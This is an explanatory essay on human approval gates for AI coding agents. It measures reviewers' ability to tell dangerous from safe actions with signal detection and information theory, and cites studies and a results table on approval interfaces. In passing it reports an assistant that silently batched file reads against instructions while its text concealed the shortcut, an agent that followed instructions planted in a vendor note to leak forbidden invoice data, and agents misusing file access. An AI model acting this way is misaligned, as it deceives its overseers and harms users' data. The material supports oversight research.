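# How much an approve-or-deny reviewer can distinguish

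## What an approve-or-deny reviewer does

An approval gate is a point where an AI agent stops and waits for a person to approve or deny an action it has proposed. The agent is a program built around a large language model, an AI system that produces text. When the model writes a request to use a tool (a command line, a file editor, a web browser), the program carries out the request and returns the result to the model. Each such request is a tool call. A coding agent is an agent that develops software. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a coding agent's commands can delete data and its file reads can expose secrets without leaving a trace in the finished code.

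The reviewer is the person at the gate, and their answer is the verdict. In the basic case, the verdict is either approve or deny. A gate is useful to the extent that the reviewer denies dangerous actions and approves safe ones. How well people do this depends partly on the people themselves and partly on how much information a one-word answer can convey.

### One request through the gate

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug. To run the project's tests, the model writes a tool call containing the shell command `npm test`, a typed instruction to the operating system. Claude Code first compares the command with its permission rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks the rules that forbid an action, then those that require asking the developer, then those that allow an action outright, and applies the first rule that matches. It runs read-only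 commands, such as `ls`, which lists files, without asking.

If the command hasn't already been allowed or blocked and the session is in Manual mode, a prompt shows the developer a short description, "Run the test suite", followed by the command. The developer then chooses whether to proceed. Choosing "Yes" runs the command once. A second option approves the command and saves a rule that lets commands beginning with `npm test` run without a prompt in later sessions on the same project. Another approves the command and switches the session to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the developer's place. Choosing "No", the last option, prevents the command from running.

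The surrounding program, not the model, enforces the reviewer's decision, so a denial blocks an action even if the model would have taken it.

Other systems work similarly. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where the agent can propose an action and wait for a yes or no before it writes a file, runs a command or submits a job. Edits inside the user's own project folders need no approval, while job submissions always need confirmation under the default setting. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) includes an "Approval Gate" pattern that follows the same order, blocking plainly dangerous actions, allowing plainly harmless ones and sending the rest to a human. The reviewer therefore sees only the actions that earlier rules neither blocked nor allowed, and the mix of dangerous and safe actions among them depends on how well those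 rules worked.

### The four outcomes

An action is either dangerous or safe, and the reviewer either denies or approves it. That makes four outcomes.

| | Reviewer denies | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | Hit | Miss |
| Safe action | False alarm | Correct approval |

The terms "miss" and "false alarm" come from signal detection theory, which studies how observers tell a signal from noise. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) apply it to people who oversee AI systems. A miss lets the damage happen, while a false alarm wastes time because the agent has to find another way or the developer has to do the job by hand.

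Suppose an agent asks its reviewer to approve 1,000 actions, 20 of which are dangerous. The prevalence, the share of reviewed actions that are dangerous, is 2%. If the reviewer denies 15 of the 20 dangerous actions, its hit rate is 75%. If it also denies 49 of the 980 safe actions, its false-alarm rate is 5%. Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, because one that denied everything would have a perfect hit rate but be useless, since it would also block every safe action.

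Rubber-stamping means approving every action without judging it, so the rubber-stamper's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both zero. In the example above, the rubber-stamper is right 980 times out of 1,000 and the conscientious reviewer only 946 times, so a simple count of correct answers ranks the rubber-stamper higher. A log of verdicts may not distinguish them either, because a careful reviewer may also approve every request on a day with no dangerous ones. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a grim example outside software, in which officers approved the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic of the target.

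All of this assumes that "dangerous" has a settled meaning, but the command alone often doesn't show whether an action is dangerous. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of a request to delete all `.tmp` files in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the user's project works and what the user wanted. An action can also be within the agent's permissions but unwelcome. One developer interviewed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects as well. A workable definition is that an action is dangerous if a reviewer who knew its full effects would have denied it. This makes the reviewer's own aims the standard, which is hard to measure from outside but seems right for a gate meant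 to protect that person's work.

### How much one answer can hold

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Two tosses of a fair coin give two bits. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 gives only about 0.08 bits per toss, because the result is almost certain before you look.

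An approve-or-deny verdict carries at most one bit of information, and only when approvals and denials are equally common. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. At that rate, a verdict taken by itself carries a little over a third of a bit.

That is the most information a verdict can give about danger, and the true amount may be far lower. A reviewer who decided each request by tossing a fair coin would produce verdicts that each carry a full bit of information, but none of it would be about the action. The relevant measure is mutual information, the average number of bits a verdict gives about whether the action was dangerous.

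### Where the information gets lost

Information about danger can be lost at four points between the action and its consequences: what evidence the reviewer sees, how closely they examine it, which answers they can give, and how those answers are used.

The reviewer starts with incomplete evidence, because a prompt usually shows a command but not its effects, which are what make it dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. One request can be harmless and another with identical wording ruinous, and the reviewer cannot tell them apart from the prompt alone. Uninformative approval prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 reports the paper examines.

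Even when a reviewer has the evidence, they may not take it in. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests and let them choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers. Even among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so any error probably makes respondents look more careful than they are.

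A reviewer who understands a request perfectly can still only approve or deny it. One who would allow the agent to delete the old log files but not last week's can't express that with either answer. Denials can also mean different things. Salerno and colleagues contrast two users who both press "No", one meaning "you may not read my passwords file" and the other meaning that the agent should attempt nothing that requires the password.

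A reviewer may also be unable to tell what the agent does with an answer. One interviewee in the same study refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking and kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The new approach may have respected them. Agents are designed to look for alternatives, and that is often what the user wants.

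Gaube and colleagues divide the work of oversight along similar lines. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. The ability to intervene matters only after that. A later stage cannot restore information lost at an earlier one, so ten answer buttons instead of two will not help a reviewer who has no idea what `setup.py` contains. The reviewer can open the file to get evidence that the prompt didn't include, but this takes the time that the prompt was supposed to save.

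### Stopping an action and teaching the agent

A verdict can stop the proposed action, and it can also teach the agent something about which actions to propose next. Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between real-time oversight, in which a person halts or overrides a single output, and systemic oversight, in which people recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system.

One bit is enough in principle to stop a command, because the program needs only a yes or no on whether to run it. Teaching the agent takes more information. Suppose a developer refuses a change to a database because a colleague is using it that afternoon. The refusal stops the change but teaches the agent almost nothing, since the agent would have received the same "No" if the change were a bad idea altogether.

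Claude Code's prompt lets a developer deny a request with or without giving a reason. If the developer selects "No" and types a comment, the program sends the comment to the model as the reason for the denial, and the model continues working. If the developer types nothing, the turn normally ends there. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that always supplies a reason, though its approver is another language model rather than a person. When that approver blocks a command, the system sends the agent a description of the harm or boundary at issue, with instructions to choose a safer alternative and not to retry the same operation in another form.

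A system that adapts to its user's past decisions also learns from approvals. It will treat a run of them as evidence of a preference, but Salerno and colleagues warn that they may instead result from fatigue, habit or a looming deadline.

### Why gates are common

Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found approval of individual actions in 15. This is partly because an approval gate is easy to build. A developer who makes an agent with Anthropic's software kit can add one by supplying a single function, which the kit calls whenever no earlier rule has settled a request. The alternative, listing in advance everything the agent may do, is much harder because new sub-goals arise during a task and the user cannot foresee them all.

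Claude Code no longer asks developers to approve most actions by default. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode, and developers have to choose Manual mode to review most actions themselves. Claude Code still asks for approval when a rule requires it.

A gate also assigns responsibility to the person who pressed the button, but that person may not really be responsible. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective only if they have four things: the causal power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and the intention to reduce the risk. They argue that the first three also make a person morally responsible. A working gate gives the reviewer the causal power but not the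 knowledge, and a reviewer who lacks that knowledge can be held responsible for a decision they were in no position to make.

### What the law requires

Law is the remaining reason. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

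- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

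An approve-or-deny gate gives a reviewer some of the power to override and intervene that the article requires, but contributes little to the understanding, awareness and interpretation it also requires. The article doesn't set a hit rate that a reviewer must reach. Being aware of automation bias may not help much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve. This is only indirect evidence, because knowing about incidents is not the same as knowing about one's own automation bias.

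These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page, they will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the systems covered by Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the earlier date covers stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, while the later date covers AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety legislation. A coding agent on a developer's laptop would not ordinarily belong to either group.

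## Measuring how much a verdict distinguishes

Suppose an agent submits 10,000 actions to a reviewer, and 100 of them (1%) are dangerous. The reviewer denies 60 of the dangerous actions, a hit rate of 60%, and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Only 11% of the 555 denials are correct. Of the 9,445 approved actions, 40 (about 0.4%) are dangerous.

Signal detection theory and information theory each condense these counts into one number. In signal detection theory, the number is the reviewer's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), which is about 1.9. A reviewer with that sensitivity and no bias toward either verdict would get about 83% right on a test with equal numbers of dangerous and safe actions. In information theory, it is the mutual information between verdict and danger, which is only about 0.016 bits per verdict. Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer can tell dangerous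 actions from safe ones whatever the mix, while mutual information measures how much the verdicts reveal when almost every action is safe.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory starts from the idea that evidence is noisy. The encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces this idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the same weight feels slightly heavier on some lifts than on others. An 18-gram weight will therefore sometimes feel heavier than a 20-gram one, and someone who then picks it as the heavier weight is reporting what they felt rather than guessing.

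At a gate, each action arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Dangerous actions arouse more on average than harmless ones, but the two overlap, because a harmless clean-up script can look alarming and a ruinous script can look routine. The theory's simplest version assumes that suspicion follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) for each kind of action, with the same standard deviation. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′. The reviewer denies any action that arouses more suspicion than a set threshold, called the criterion.

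Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but the two rates are enough to work out both quantities. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. The reviewer denies 5% of safe actions, so the criterion must lie 1.64 standard deviations above the average safe action. The reviewer also denies 60% of dangerous actions, which puts the same criterion 0.25 standard deviations below the average dangerous one. The averages are therefore about 1.9 apart. In general:

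d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A d′ of zero means that the reviewer can't tell the two kinds apart at all. The usual measure of the criterion, c, is its distance from the midpoint between the averages:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here c is about 0.7. The positive sign means that the reviewer leans towards approving.

Wixted shows how average scores can mislead without this separation, using a test in which people say whether they have seen a face before. One participant classifies 84% of both the old and the new faces correctly. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old. Both have a d′ of 2 and differ only in how readily they answer "old", but their average scores of 84% and 74% make the first seem to have the better memory.

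In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) make the case for applying the theory to AI oversight. They argue that oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, which is affected by both their sensitivity to errors and their tendency to report one when they see some evidence of it. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either.

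Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental. It implies that a reviewer with low sensitivity needs better evidence or more skill, while one with a high criterion may only need different instructions or incentives. A warning to "be careful" could raise the hit rate simply by making the reviewer deny more of everything, which would leave d′ unchanged. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias (2026)* applies the same distinction to people who take advice from AI, where two systems could produce equal overall performance but lead their users towards different kinds of error.

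The same hit rate can go with very different values of d′. In one condition of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach? (2026)*, participants approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts and denied the rest, so their hit rate was about 60%, like that of the reviewer above. That hit rate would mean a d′ of 1.9 if their false-alarm rate were 5%, but only 0.5 if it were 40%.

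Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design tests of how well people work with AI. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, they propose scoring false alarms as well as hits. They mix true but surprising statements in with the errors, so candidates also have to leave correct material alone.

A reviewer with a high d′ can still block too many safe actions to be usable. *Beyond Accuracy (2026)*, which studies language models as overseers, explains its terms using an example with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. Those rates give a d′ of 2.1, slightly better than the human reviewer's 1.9, but a gate with those rates would block 58% of safe actions.

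### The ROC curve

A reviewer who becomes more suspicious catches more dangerous actions but also blocks more safe ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves. The table gives three points on the curve for a d′ of 1.9, again with 10,000 actions of which 100 are dangerous. Its last column gives the mutual information.

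| Criterion (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous actions approved | Safe actions denied | Bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30% | 0.8% | 70 | 76 | 0.012 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 5% | 40 | 495 | 0.016 |
| −0.3 | 90% | 27% | 10 | 2,660 | 0.013 |

A reviewer who can't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones falls on the diagonal of the plot, where the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate. Hughes, Kopetzky and McRoberts (2020), who study predictions of crop disease in *Mutual Information as a Performance Measure for Binary Predictors*, point out that a result on this diagonal is uninformative because the probability of disease is the same after the test as before it. Likewise, a reviewer who denies 5% of dangerous actions and 5% of safe ones creates work without reducing the share of dangerous actions among those that run.

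The further the curve bows away from the diagonal, the better the reviewer discriminates. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous action looks more suspicious to the reviewer than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for a reviewer who can't discriminate, 0.91 for one with a d′ of 1.9, and 1 for one who discriminates perfectly.

These figures depend on the equal bell curves, which may poorly describe what a reviewer at a gate sees. Wixted notes that real ROC curves often depart from the predicted shape, and that some rival theories treat the evidence as all-or-nothing. A reviewer's evidence could be like that, since a command that deletes the user's home folder is visibly dangerous, while damage hidden inside `setup.py` doesn't appear in the prompt at all.

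Greater suspicion raises a reviewer's hit rate much less when the evidence is missing. Suppose the reviewer recognises 58% of dangerous actions with certainty and cannot tell the rest from safe ones. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its hit rate would still be 60%. If it became suspicious enough to deny 27% of safe actions, its hit rate would rise only to 69%, compared with 90% in the table.

Distinguishing these two accounts takes several pairs of rates, which researchers can get by changing the instructions or by asking people how confident they are. The area under an ROC curve drawn from those pairs is often the safer summary, because it doesn't assume the bell curves.

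### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory approaches the same table by way of uncertainty. In *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, Benish (2020) builds the idea up from surprise. The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits, which is zero for a certain event. When 1% of actions are dangerous, learning that an action is dangerous is worth 6.6 bits of surprise, and learning that it is safe only about 0.01. The average, with each outcome weighted by its probability, is the entropy:

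H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an action before the reviewer answers, and at a prevalence of 1% it is about 0.081 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which the verdict reduces that uncertainty.

After a denial, the chance that the action was dangerous is 11%, which has an entropy of about 0.49 bits. After an approval, the chance is 0.4%, which has an entropy of about 0.039 bits. Denials make up 5.55% of verdicts and approvals 94.45%, so the average remaining uncertainty is about 0.065 bits. The uncertainty before the verdict was 0.081 bits, so a verdict provides 0.016 bits of information on average.

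A denial increases uncertainty about whether an action is safe. Before it, the action was almost certainly safe, and afterwards there is a real possibility that it wasn't. The denial is still informative because it changes the probability a lot. Benish measures the information in a single result by the size of that change, which he calls relative entropy. By this measure, each denial provides about 0.24 bits and each approval about 0.003. Denials therefore provide more than four-fifths of the information, although only one verdict in eighteen is a denial.

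A reviewer with the same d′ would convey far more if dangerous actions were more common. If 10% of actions were dangerous, each verdict would convey about 0.13 bits. The reviewer's channel capacity, which is the most a verdict could convey on average at any prevalence, is about 0.28 bits, reached when slightly under half of the actions are dangerous.

A rubber-stamper's verdict never varies, so it carries exactly zero bits, but its d′ has no value because z(0) is minus infinity. d′ also has no value for a careful reviewer who made no mistakes in a short test. Researchers usually adjust the counts slightly to avoid this problem. Wixted replaces a rate of zero with half an event divided by the number of trials. Peh and colleagues recommend a similar method, which adds half an event to each count.

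These adjustments can badly mislead when dangerous actions are rare. For a reviewer who approved all of 20 dangerous actions and 980 safe ones, Wixted's adjustment raises the hit rate from 0 to 2.5% and the false-alarm rate from 0 to 0.05%, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. The d′ is above zero only because the reviewer saw fewer dangerous actions than safe ones. Anyone who calculates d′ from approval logs should first check that the reviewer denies anything at all.

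### Two ceilings on a verdict

The uncertainty that remains after a verdict can't be negative, so a verdict can't remove more uncertainty about whether an action was dangerous than there was at the start. The first ceiling on the information a verdict carries is therefore H(prevalence). At a prevalence of 1% this is 0.081 bits, and only a reviewer who made no mistakes would reach it. Better evidence, more time and graded answers can all recover more of those 0.081 bits, but they can't exceed that total.

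The second ceiling is the entropy of the verdict, H(share denied). Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals this entropy minus the entropy that remains once we know whether the action was dangerous. The remainder can't be negative, so a verdict carries at most H(share denied). The reviewer in the example denies 5.55% of actions, and H(5.55%) is about 0.309 bits. Of that, 0.293 bits remain even when we know which actions were dangerous, because the reviewer denies some safe actions and approves others. The difference is again 0.016 bits. For someone who approves 97% of requests, the ceiling is about 0.19 bits.

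The lower of the two ceilings sets the limit. If 1% of actions are dangerous, a reviewer who approves 97% of requests can convey at most 0.081 bits, not 0.19. The second ceiling matters when a reviewer denies actions less often than danger occurs. Suppose 10% of actions are dangerous and the reviewer denies 3%, correctly every time. There are 0.47 bits to learn and the verdict could carry up to 0.19, but it carries about 0.11 because the reviewer still approves 70% of the dangerous actions.

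### What a few bits are worth

An average of 0.016 bits is about a fifth of everything there was to learn, so the small figure is not enough reason to remove the gate. Some useful medical tests supply no larger a share. Benish analyses a study of 1,057 patients with suspected blood clots in the deep veins, 18% of whom had one. A blood test called the d-dimer supplied 0.125 of the available 0.68 bits, a little under a fifth, yet a negative result cut the chance of a clot from 18% to about 5%. The comparison is rough, because the fraction of uncertainty a test removes also depends on prevalence.

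The value of the reviewer's information depends on the losses it prevents. Suppose each dangerous action that runs costs $10,000, each wrongly denied action costs $20, and each review takes $1 of the reviewer's time. Without a gate, the 100 dangerous actions would cost $1 million. With the gate, the 40 misses cost $400,000, the false alarms cost $9,900, and the reviews cost $10,000. The gate saves about $580,000, or about $3,600 for every bit the reviewer supplies.

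If each dangerous action cost only $100, the same reviewer would prevent $6,000 of damage at a cost of $19,900. The bits and d′ would not change, but the gate would lose money.

Ranking reviewers by bits can put them in the wrong order. In the table above, the most suspicious reviewer conveys less information than the middle one, 0.013 bits against 0.016. But at $10,000 per dangerous action, the suspicious reviewer's mistakes cost about $153,000 and the middle one's about $410,000. The best criterion depends on costs, which the formula for mutual information doesn't include. In Benish's example, the death of a patient who had an even chance of survival carries the same amount of information as a coin landing heads.

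Researchers accepted this limitation early on. According to the review *Fifty years of Shannon information theory*, Good and Card proposed information measures for medical diagnosis in 1971 as substitutes for costs and benefits, which are generally hard to estimate. Using them this way is also sensible for an approve-or-deny reviewer, as long as nobody treats a small number of bits as proof of a small benefit.

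### How much of the outcome is due to the reviewer

Entropy can also measure the reviewer's share in what happens. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure of causal responsibility, meaning how much a person actually contributes to an outcome, as opposed to the duties they hold on paper. It is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows everything the machine measured, concluded and selected:

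responsibility = H(outcome, given the machine's part) / H(outcome)

A value of 0 means the machine's part fully determines the outcome, so the outcome would have been the same without the person. A value of 1 means the outcome doesn't depend on the machine's part.

Suppose a gate adds a warning label to 5% of actions, and the reviewer denies 60% of the labelled actions and 1% of the others. The verdict has an entropy of about 0.24 bits, or 0.125 bits once we know whether the action was labelled. The reviewer's responsibility is the ratio of the second figure to the first, about 0.52. If the reviewer denied every labelled action and approved the rest, their responsibility would be zero, even though a person would still be entering each verdict.

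Douer and Meyer applied the model to autonomous weapons and found that the human share is often low even when the person performs major functions. They conclude that policies that keep a human "in the loop" are misleading. The model assumes that people are perfectly rational and know exactly how good the machine is, so its predictions might have failed with real people.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with the help of automated aids of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both the participants' measured responsibility and their own ratings of it. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better aid. They relied on the aid too little and so took on more responsibility than was good for the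 result.

This exception shows why a responsibility score can't replace a measure of sensitivity. A reviewer who ignored the warning label and tossed a coin would score 1 while contributing only noise. If the reviewer instead always followed an excellent label, their verdicts could be very informative about danger, but they would score 0 because the information came from the label. ResQu measures whether the reviewer influences the outcome, and d′ is still needed to find out whether that influence is good.

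The measure is also an average over many decisions, and it assumes that the person's behaviour stays the same. Douer and Meyer (2023) acknowledge in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that fatigue or learning breaks this assumption, and they suggest limiting the calculation to stable periods. The mutual information of a verdict has the same weakness. If a reviewer is careful in the morning and approves everything in the afternoon, the day's average does not accurately describe either period.

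An average also doesn't help in judging a single accident, so the same paper adds two measures for individual events. The first compares the person's final beliefs with those that the machine's information alone would have supported, and it is zero if the person's own observations changed nothing. The second measures how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew. A reviewer who sees only what the agent shows them and approves a command that turns out to be ruinous would score zero on the first measure but could get the highest score on the second.

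### Both measures need agreed labels

To calculate d′ or mutual information, someone must first label each action as dangerous or safe. When dangerous actions are rare, even a few labeling errors distort both measures substantially. Suppose the people who label the 10,000 actions in the example wrongly mark 1% of the safe ones as dangerous. That adds 99 harmless actions to the 100 dangerous ones. The reviewer rightly approves nearly all of the 99, but each approval now counts as a miss. The measured hit rate falls from 60% to 33% and d′ from 1.9 to 1.2, although the reviewer's decisions haven't changed.

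A generally suspicious overseer will deny some dangerous actions by luck, so a correct denial doesn't show that the overseer recognized the danger. *Beyond Accuracy* accounts for this by also recording whether the overseer's stated reason names the criterion that the rejected item violated. An approve-or-deny gate usually doesn't collect reasons, so it can't make this check.

Some labels also depend on values rather than facts. Langer and colleagues point out that measuring how well people detect unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Similarly, one user might welcome an action that another would forbid as too risky, so the same reviewer can have a different d′ under each user's standard.

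## What the reviewer is shown

A reviewer's d′ depends on what the prompt shows, so the same person can have a high d′ at one gate and a d′ of zero at another. If a thousand agents each ask to run `python3 setup.py` and ten of the scripts are malicious, a reviewer who sees only the identical prompts cannot deny those ten at a higher rate than the rest, except by chance.

### The data-processing inequality

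A theorem called the data-processing inequality covers this case and many less extreme ones. It states that a verdict can't carry more information about whether an action is dangerous than the evidence behind the verdict does. If D is whether the action is dangerous, E is the evidence, V is the verdict and I is mutual information, then:

I(D; V) ≤ I(D; E)

The theorem needs one condition, which is that danger affects the verdict only through the evidence. The proof is short. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017), which deals with telling two classes of events apart, splits the information that evidence and verdict jointly carry about D in two ways:

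I(D; E, V) = I(D; E) + I(D; V | E) = I(D; V) + I(D; E | V)

The term I(D; V | E) is the information about D that the verdict would add for someone who already had the evidence, and it is zero under the condition above. The last term can't be negative, so I(D; E) is at least as large as I(D; V).

"Evidence" here has to include both what the prompt shows and whatever else the reviewer knows, such as what a developer remembers from writing `setup.py` last week.

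The limit is easy to calculate in a simple case where 100 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the prompts make 60 of those obvious while the other 40 look just like the 9,900 safe ones. Knowing whether each action is dangerous would take an average of 0.081 bits per action, and the prompts provide only about 0.043. A perfectly attentive reviewer denies the 60 and gets all 0.043 bits. The reviewer can catch some of the other 40 only by denying the same fraction of the safe actions, so catching 20 more would mean blocking about 4,950 safe actions.

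Rearranging the evidence may still be worth doing, even though it can't raise this limit. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, points out that processing data can make a calculation tractable, reduce the impact of noise and improve a visualisation, but can't make up for missing data. A reviewer usually takes in much less than the screen contains, and a better layout could narrow that gap.

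### Prompts that hide what a command does

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives some idea of how missing evidence leads to damage. It covers 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. About 70% were issues filed on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Problems with the user's review were among the causes in 105 reports. These include the 31 with uninformative prompts and 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking, with a few reports in both groups.

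One of the paper's examples is `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a Rust program. If the project depends on a malicious package, that package's build script can read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, and change their command-line settings. The approval prompt shows `cargo build` whether or not the project depends on such a package.

A longer prompt doesn't necessarily help the reviewer. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and Codex requested permission for a chain of shell commands that checked for the file, edited it and then searched it. Everything relevant was on the screen, but the user had to be able to read shell commands to understand it. The prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place, so a user who accepted would have given up review of many later edits to get through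 this one.

These are counts of reports, not rates. Nobody knows how many prompts users of these agents answered without incident, and a good prompt that led to a denial leaves nothing to report, so 31 out of 290 doesn't mean that 11% of prompts are uninformative. The count of 31 may well understate the harm. The paper argues that excessive and uninformative prompts push people into approving everything automatically, in which case some of the 80 stem partly from the same problem. Tired users may plausibly do this, but a bug report rarely shows why someone switched the prompts off.

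Tools from outside suppliers add another gap. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets online services offer operations such as sending an email or deleting a file. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* notes that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description cover everything it does.

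The paper on filesystems proposes showing effects instead of commands. Its system, YoloFS, lets a command run but holds back its file changes until the user commits them, so the user reviews a list of files that the agent modified, deleted or renamed. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS stops before a sensitive read and names the file, as in "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?" A developer can answer that far more easily than a question about `cargo build`. The agents see the effects too. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, they noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and YoloFS held back the changes in the other 3 for the user. The test measured agents, and people reviewing the same list might do better or worse.

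### The agent's own account

A prompt often includes a description that the agent wrote, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open fifty files one at a time. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty with a single batched call. The shortcut is visible in the log of tool calls but not in the assistant's text. When nine people judged sessions from the text alone, they identified none of the 15 in which the assistant had followed the instructions, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance.

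The data-processing inequality limits any observer, human or machine, to the information the text contains. That information is zero only if the text would be equally likely whether or not the assistant complied, so the theorem alone doesn't support Shin's conclusion that no observer can detect the shortcut from text. The score of zero out of 15 is also hard to interpret without the score for sessions that broke the instructions, since raters who distrusted every session would get the same result. The practical advice that a gate should take its facts from the program that runs the tools still holds.

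### Forbidden data and an approved recipient

Even an accurate record of the next action can leave out what makes the action dangerous. Suppose an agent is checking a company's supplier invoices, and the user has told it that the outside auditor may receive the totals but not the individual rows. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user permits the tool and has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but the request doesn't show that the file's contents were copied from the raw rows several steps earlier.

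Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) call this a cumulative authorization failure in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They tested four approval interfaces on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 people per interface. After two practice trials, each person approved or denied 12 proposed actions, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and had up to 12 steps.

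The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The second interface added the exact arguments of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a full log of events in time order. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL), presented the same facts as the log but connected them, with the restriction quoted at the top, the relevant events highlighted, and their combined effect shown just above the buttons. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether that broke the restriction.

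The first two columns of results below are the study's counts, each out of 120 requests. D′, criterion and bits are calculated from those counts, with half the requests dangerous. Workload is the score on a standard questionnaire, where higher means more demanding.

| Interface | Unsafe approved | Benign approved | d′ | Criterion (c) | Bits per verdict | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
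| Conventional prompt | 66 (55%) | 110 (92%) | 1.26 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 52 (43%) | 108 (90%) | 1.45 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 1.60 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| CCL | 29 (24%) | 103 (86%) | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

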